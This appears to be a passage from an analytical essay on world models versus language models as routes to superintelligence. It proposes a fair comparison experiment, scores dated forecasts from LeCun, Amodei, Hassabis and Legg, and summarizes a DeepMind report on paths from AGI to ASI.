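The hardest test for the world model is a comparison with the model that gets more text. If the reducible loss on text falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, halving the compute for text raises that loss by about 3.5%. Video would have to make up for this increase before it showed any benefit. Tong and colleagues avoided the increase by giving both models the same amount of text. Their approach makes sense if developers have run out of text, but a fair comparison would then use the extra compute to train the text-only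 model on repeated text or to make its network larger.

The researchers would then give all the models the same further training in following instructions and reasoning, and score them on programming, science, mathematics other than geometry, and text puzzles that don't involve position or movement. Detecting a small gain would take many questions. With 1,000 questions and scores near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.2 points, if we treat the scores as independent, so a true gain of two points could easily go undetected. With 5,000 questions, the standard error falls to one point. Repeating each training run with different random starting weights would show how much the results vary by chance.

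The experiment would also have to cover several model sizes, because the prediction is about scaling. The most important result would be whether the advantage of world-model training grows with model size. A small model may not have room to learn both physics and algebra, and could do worse with video even if a larger one would do better. Tong and colleagues' main model used 1.5 billion parameters for each token, so a well-funded laboratory could run a first version of the experiment. Running it at the scale of today's best models would cost far more, because each extra row in the table requires another full training run.

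## Forecasts with dates, and how they are faring

Until a laboratory runs a comparison like that, much of what people say about the route to superintelligence is a forecast. We can score a forecast only if it has a deadline and a clear test, and many of the best-known ones have neither. They also mix claims about capability with claims about the route. A single invention would refute "Language models can't invent anything," but "Language models won't lead to human-level AI" can't be tested until human-level AI exists.

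### What language models would never do

Before he left Meta in November 2025, LeCun told the Big Technology Podcast that scaling language models would not by itself produce human-level AI. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports that he also said such a model has a gigantic memory but does not invent new solutions. The claim about invention has failed, because Claude supplied steps in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that it can't have looked up. The claim about human-level AI is untested. Even if a later version of Claude reached human level, LeCun could reply that scaling alone had not achieved it, because Claude's training includes reinforcement learning as well as text prediction.

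LeCun's 2026 statements are narrower. In February he listed code, mathematics and law among the domains where language supports reasoning, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* reports LeCun's explanation that reasoning in coding and mathematics consists of manipulating symbols. For everyday common sense and planning, he says, language models are "just never going to get there", a prediction that could be proved wrong but that no date can confirm.

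A scored list of predictions from the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives a partial test. In January 2026 the blog chose an easier and a harder task in each of five categories, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. The blog scored the predictions on 13 August, with a lot of help from two AI models.

| Category | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
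|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not yet |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film with two characters | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
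| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a very good ten-hour text adventure | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

If the probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. By mid-August it had clearly completed two, probably a third, and arguably two more. The author concludes that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than the forecasts implied, but warns that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

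The Pokémon result counts against LeCun's statement, in the same conversation with Gamble, that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May after about 112,000 steps spread over months, and Claude Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours. Neither could have done this without predicting the results of some of its moves. But Pokémon mostly doesn't advance until the player acts, and there are many guides to it online. In Slay the Spire, a card game, agents with software built specially for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. The birthday party and the wedding are closer to the everyday planning LeCun has in mind, and his statement hasn't yet been proven wrong for those tasks.

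Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the author's expectations, while progress in video roughly matched them. This slightly favours the view that language models will reach superintelligence first, but the comparison uses only two tasks in each category and one person's expectations. Even a success in video would show only that the film looked coherent, not that the physics was right, and none of the ten tasks involves a robot.

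LeCun's most recent forecast may already have failed, depending on what he meant. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that the next AI breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, not from language models, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report that cites The Korea Herald. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. He can fairly answer that he meant a breakthrough in how AI works, not in what people do with it. He also said that nobody has a robot that can do a task without any training for it. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 controls robots on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for, which would be a counterexample if outsiders can reproduce it.

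### Deadlines from the world-model companies

At Davos in January 2025, while he still worked for Meta, LeCun forecast that a new paradigm for AI architectures would emerge "within the next three to five years", according to a World Economic Forum transcript. He said it might not have the limitations of current systems. The window runs from January 2028 to January 2030. The forecast is worded so loosely that a language model with a good long-term memory might count.

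Around Christmas 2025, LeCun told the Financial Times that "baby" versions of his new architecture would appear within 12 months and larger ones within a few years. He presents this as a path towards superintelligence but admits there may be an obstacle nobody has seen yet (Heikkilä, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*). If small research models count, LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2.1 have met the deadline, but by that standard so does V-JEPA 2, which was already six months old when he spoke. If he meant a model that people outside AMI Labs can use, the company has a few weeks left.

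AMI's own dates are slightly more definite. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* notes that LeCun promised at the launch to release the first models "quickly", and told the BBC in July that AMI would refine its model until the end of the year and hoped for industrial applications in 2027. FutureSearch's median date for a first public product, model or API is May 2028, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to January 2031. The interval is wide because Meta's laboratory under LeCun used to release models with its papers, but AMI has not, and an early deal with the healthcare company Nabla is exclusive.

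FutureSearch also gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat frontier language models on a recognized benchmark before 2028, one of the few published probabilities that compare the two approaches. Its explanation requires AMI to release the winning system, so a win by Google DeepMind or World Labs might not count. The chance for world models in general should therefore be higher. V-JEPA 2 had already beaten a system built on a language model at predicting a cook's next action, but the losing system was far from the frontier. Most of the 15% comes from similar tests of video planning and physical prediction. A win on one of these would support LeCun's architecture but would be little evidence about AGI. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models complementary to language models, so the company may not be trying to beat language models.

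The people making these forecasts need investors. LeCun's statements that language models are a dead end are also the pitch for AMI, which raised $1.03 billion without a product. FutureSearch estimates that this sum could pay a team of 30 to 50 people for years, which lets AMI set deadlines that fall long after the money has arrived. LeBrun joked about the incentive in March. Transformer quotes him predicting that world models would be the next buzzword and that in six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding". The six months ended in September. The prediction was never going to come true literally, but the $310 million raised by Odyssey and the $1 billion raised by World Labs show that the label attracts investors.

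Money affects forecasts about language models too. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells language models, said that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, do Nobel-level research in several fields within two, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five, according to Fortune (2026). The first deadline is next month, and the prediction looks likely to fail, since OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October. The other deadlines are January 2028 and January 2031.

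### Hassabis and Legg on AGI

Demis Hassabis isn't raising money for a start-up, though Google competes with companies that are. His forecasts have changed quickly. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide) gives his estimates from December 2025 and October 2026, and *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes two from the months between.

| When he spoke | What he said about AGI | Implied arrival |
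|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years away | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | "5 to 10 years away" | 2031–2036 |
| Around the end of May 2026 | "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years; "I'm updating nearer and nearer" | 2028–2029 |

The middle of Hassabis's forecast range moved about four years closer in ten months. None of the forecast periods has begun, so we can't score any of them yet, but a forecast that moves this fast is a poor basis for planning. Hassabis has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject seriously.

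His definition of AGI matters for world models. In January he said that AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to produce a new theory of physics, as well as physical intelligence, such as an elite athlete's control of the body. He said robotics was still far from this. Under that definition, his October forecast implies that robots will have such control by 2029, so either he expects robotics to advance very fast or he now has a narrower definition in mind. Marcus says he shares the January definition and predicts that AGI won't arrive this decade, so their forecasts conflict if both men keep to it.

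Hassabis has said more than most forecasters about how AGI might be reached. Fortune reports that in January he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, but not from models built exactly like today's. Almost any new design would meet that condition. In the podcast interview that Transformer cites, he gave about even odds that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. This forecast has no deadline, and people will probably argue afterwards about which ideas were big. It also fits poorly with a timeline of two to three years, because someone would have to find any missing idea, develop it and train a large model with it in that time.

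In an April interview summarized by Tom's Guide, he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. He did not say that the missing idea is a world model. One interview may not give his full list, though, and Google DeepMind calls its Genie models a stepping stone to AGI.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, forecasts an easier milestone, "minimal AGI", which he defines as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In December 2025 he gave it a 50% chance by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later (The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). On 16 September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50%, and he said it was premature for executives at Nvidia and OpenAI to claim that AGI had already arrived (CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety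 controls, FT reports*). On 25 November he provisionally raised his estimate to 65% (Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*).

Going from 50% to 65% raises the odds from 1 to about 1.9. This is a moderate update, justified by evidence nearly twice as likely if minimal AGI arrives on time as if it doesn't. In the ten weeks between the two statements, METR published its findings on faster progress at Anthropic, and Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Neither involved a world model trained on video, although Legg may have had other reasons for raising his forecast. His milestone doesn't require a robot either, so language models could reach it even if LeCun is right about household chores.

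LeCun said in February 2026 that AGI, a term he objects to, was still years away. If "years" means at least two, his forecast can't be confirmed before February 2028.

### How little a date says about the cause

If AGI arrived in 2029, Hassabis would have been right about the date, but this alone wouldn't show whether training on video, simulation and robot data had been essential. To forecast that, a person needs to estimate both the chance of AGI by that date and the chance that, if it arrives by then, it would not have come without such training.

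As an example with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI requires world-model training. She gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 if it doesn't, but 20% if it does, because world models are at an early stage.

| Illustrative | AGI by the end of 2029 | No AGI by then | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model training is essential | 10% | 40% | 50% |
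| It is not essential | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

Her forecast for AGI by 2029 is 40%, and the chance that AGI comes by then and needed world-model training is 10%. If AGI does come by 2029, her belief that such training is essential should therefore fall from 50% to 25% (10/40). If it doesn't, that belief should rise to 67%.

A second forecaster could swap the 20% and the 60%, perhaps because he thinks that world models, if they matter, will speed up progress. He would also give AGI a 40% chance by 2029, so the two forecasters' dates would score equally. But if AGI arrived by then, he would put the chance that world-model training was essential at 75%, while the first forecaster would put it at 25%.

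Hassabis and Legg have put numbers on when AGI might arrive, but not on whether scaling world models will produce it. Surveys can cover the route but not the date. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three-quarters of AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But that answer has no deadline, and someone could give it while doubting world models just as much.

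Some of the forecasts with the earliest dates name automated research as the cause. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi sees a substantial chance, though under 50%, that AI will be able to automate all AI research in 2027, and he would be surprised if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028. If he is right, it will be harder to tell whether to credit world models or automated research for superintelligence, because the automated researchers might themselves decide to train a world model.

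### World models on the paths from AGI to superintelligence

The most detailed account of what might follow AGI is *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg. Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They describe four paths from AGI to superintelligence, which could run in parallel, and give no probability for any of them.

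| Path from AGI | How it would work | Where world models come in |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power, data and larger models | Simulations could supply training data when human text runs out |
| New paradigms | A different architecture or way of training | Explicit world models are one speculative example |
| Collectives | Huge numbers of AI agents that cooperate | No particular role |
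| Recursive improvement | AI that speeds up AI research | Practice in learned simulations is an early, weak form |

World models contribute to several paths but aren't a path of their own. Genewein and colleagues call the integration "or reliable emergence" of robust internal world models a key direction for research on agents. The word "emergence" leaves room for a language model to develop one without training on video. They count this work as an evolution of the current approach and reserve "paradigm shift" for bigger changes, such as completely new architectures. They say many researchers agree that today's standard recipe is not enough for human-level AGI. The missing ingredients they name include better memory, continual learning and training agents to make robust decisions in interactive environments, but not world models.

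They think scaling is the only path for which past data allows a quantitative forecast. They estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, but they can't say how much ability that will add. World-model companies have published even less data to extrapolate from. World Labs, for example, gave no scaling curve for Atlas.

Once AGI exists, superintelligence might not require further progress in world models. A company could run millions of copies of a human-level system, each much faster than a person, and Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence. In that case, world models would matter only if they were needed to reach AGI.

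The report's best argument for learning from the physical world is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis that co-author Alexander Lerchner formulated. It holds that models trained on human writing inherit concepts such as force and causality but can't form new ones of that kind. A collective of such models might still be superintelligent through speed and numbers. To get past the barrier, a system would have to discover concepts in raw sensory data, which is close to what LeCun wants from a latent representation.

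But it would then have to test those concepts against reality, and chemical reactions and living organisms don't speed up when computers do. Genewein and colleagues warn that this could hold the growth of intelligence to the pace of experimental science. A good world model could reduce the number of experiments, provided its predictions held for materials and machines that nobody has recorded, but learned world models have so far been least reliable in those cases.
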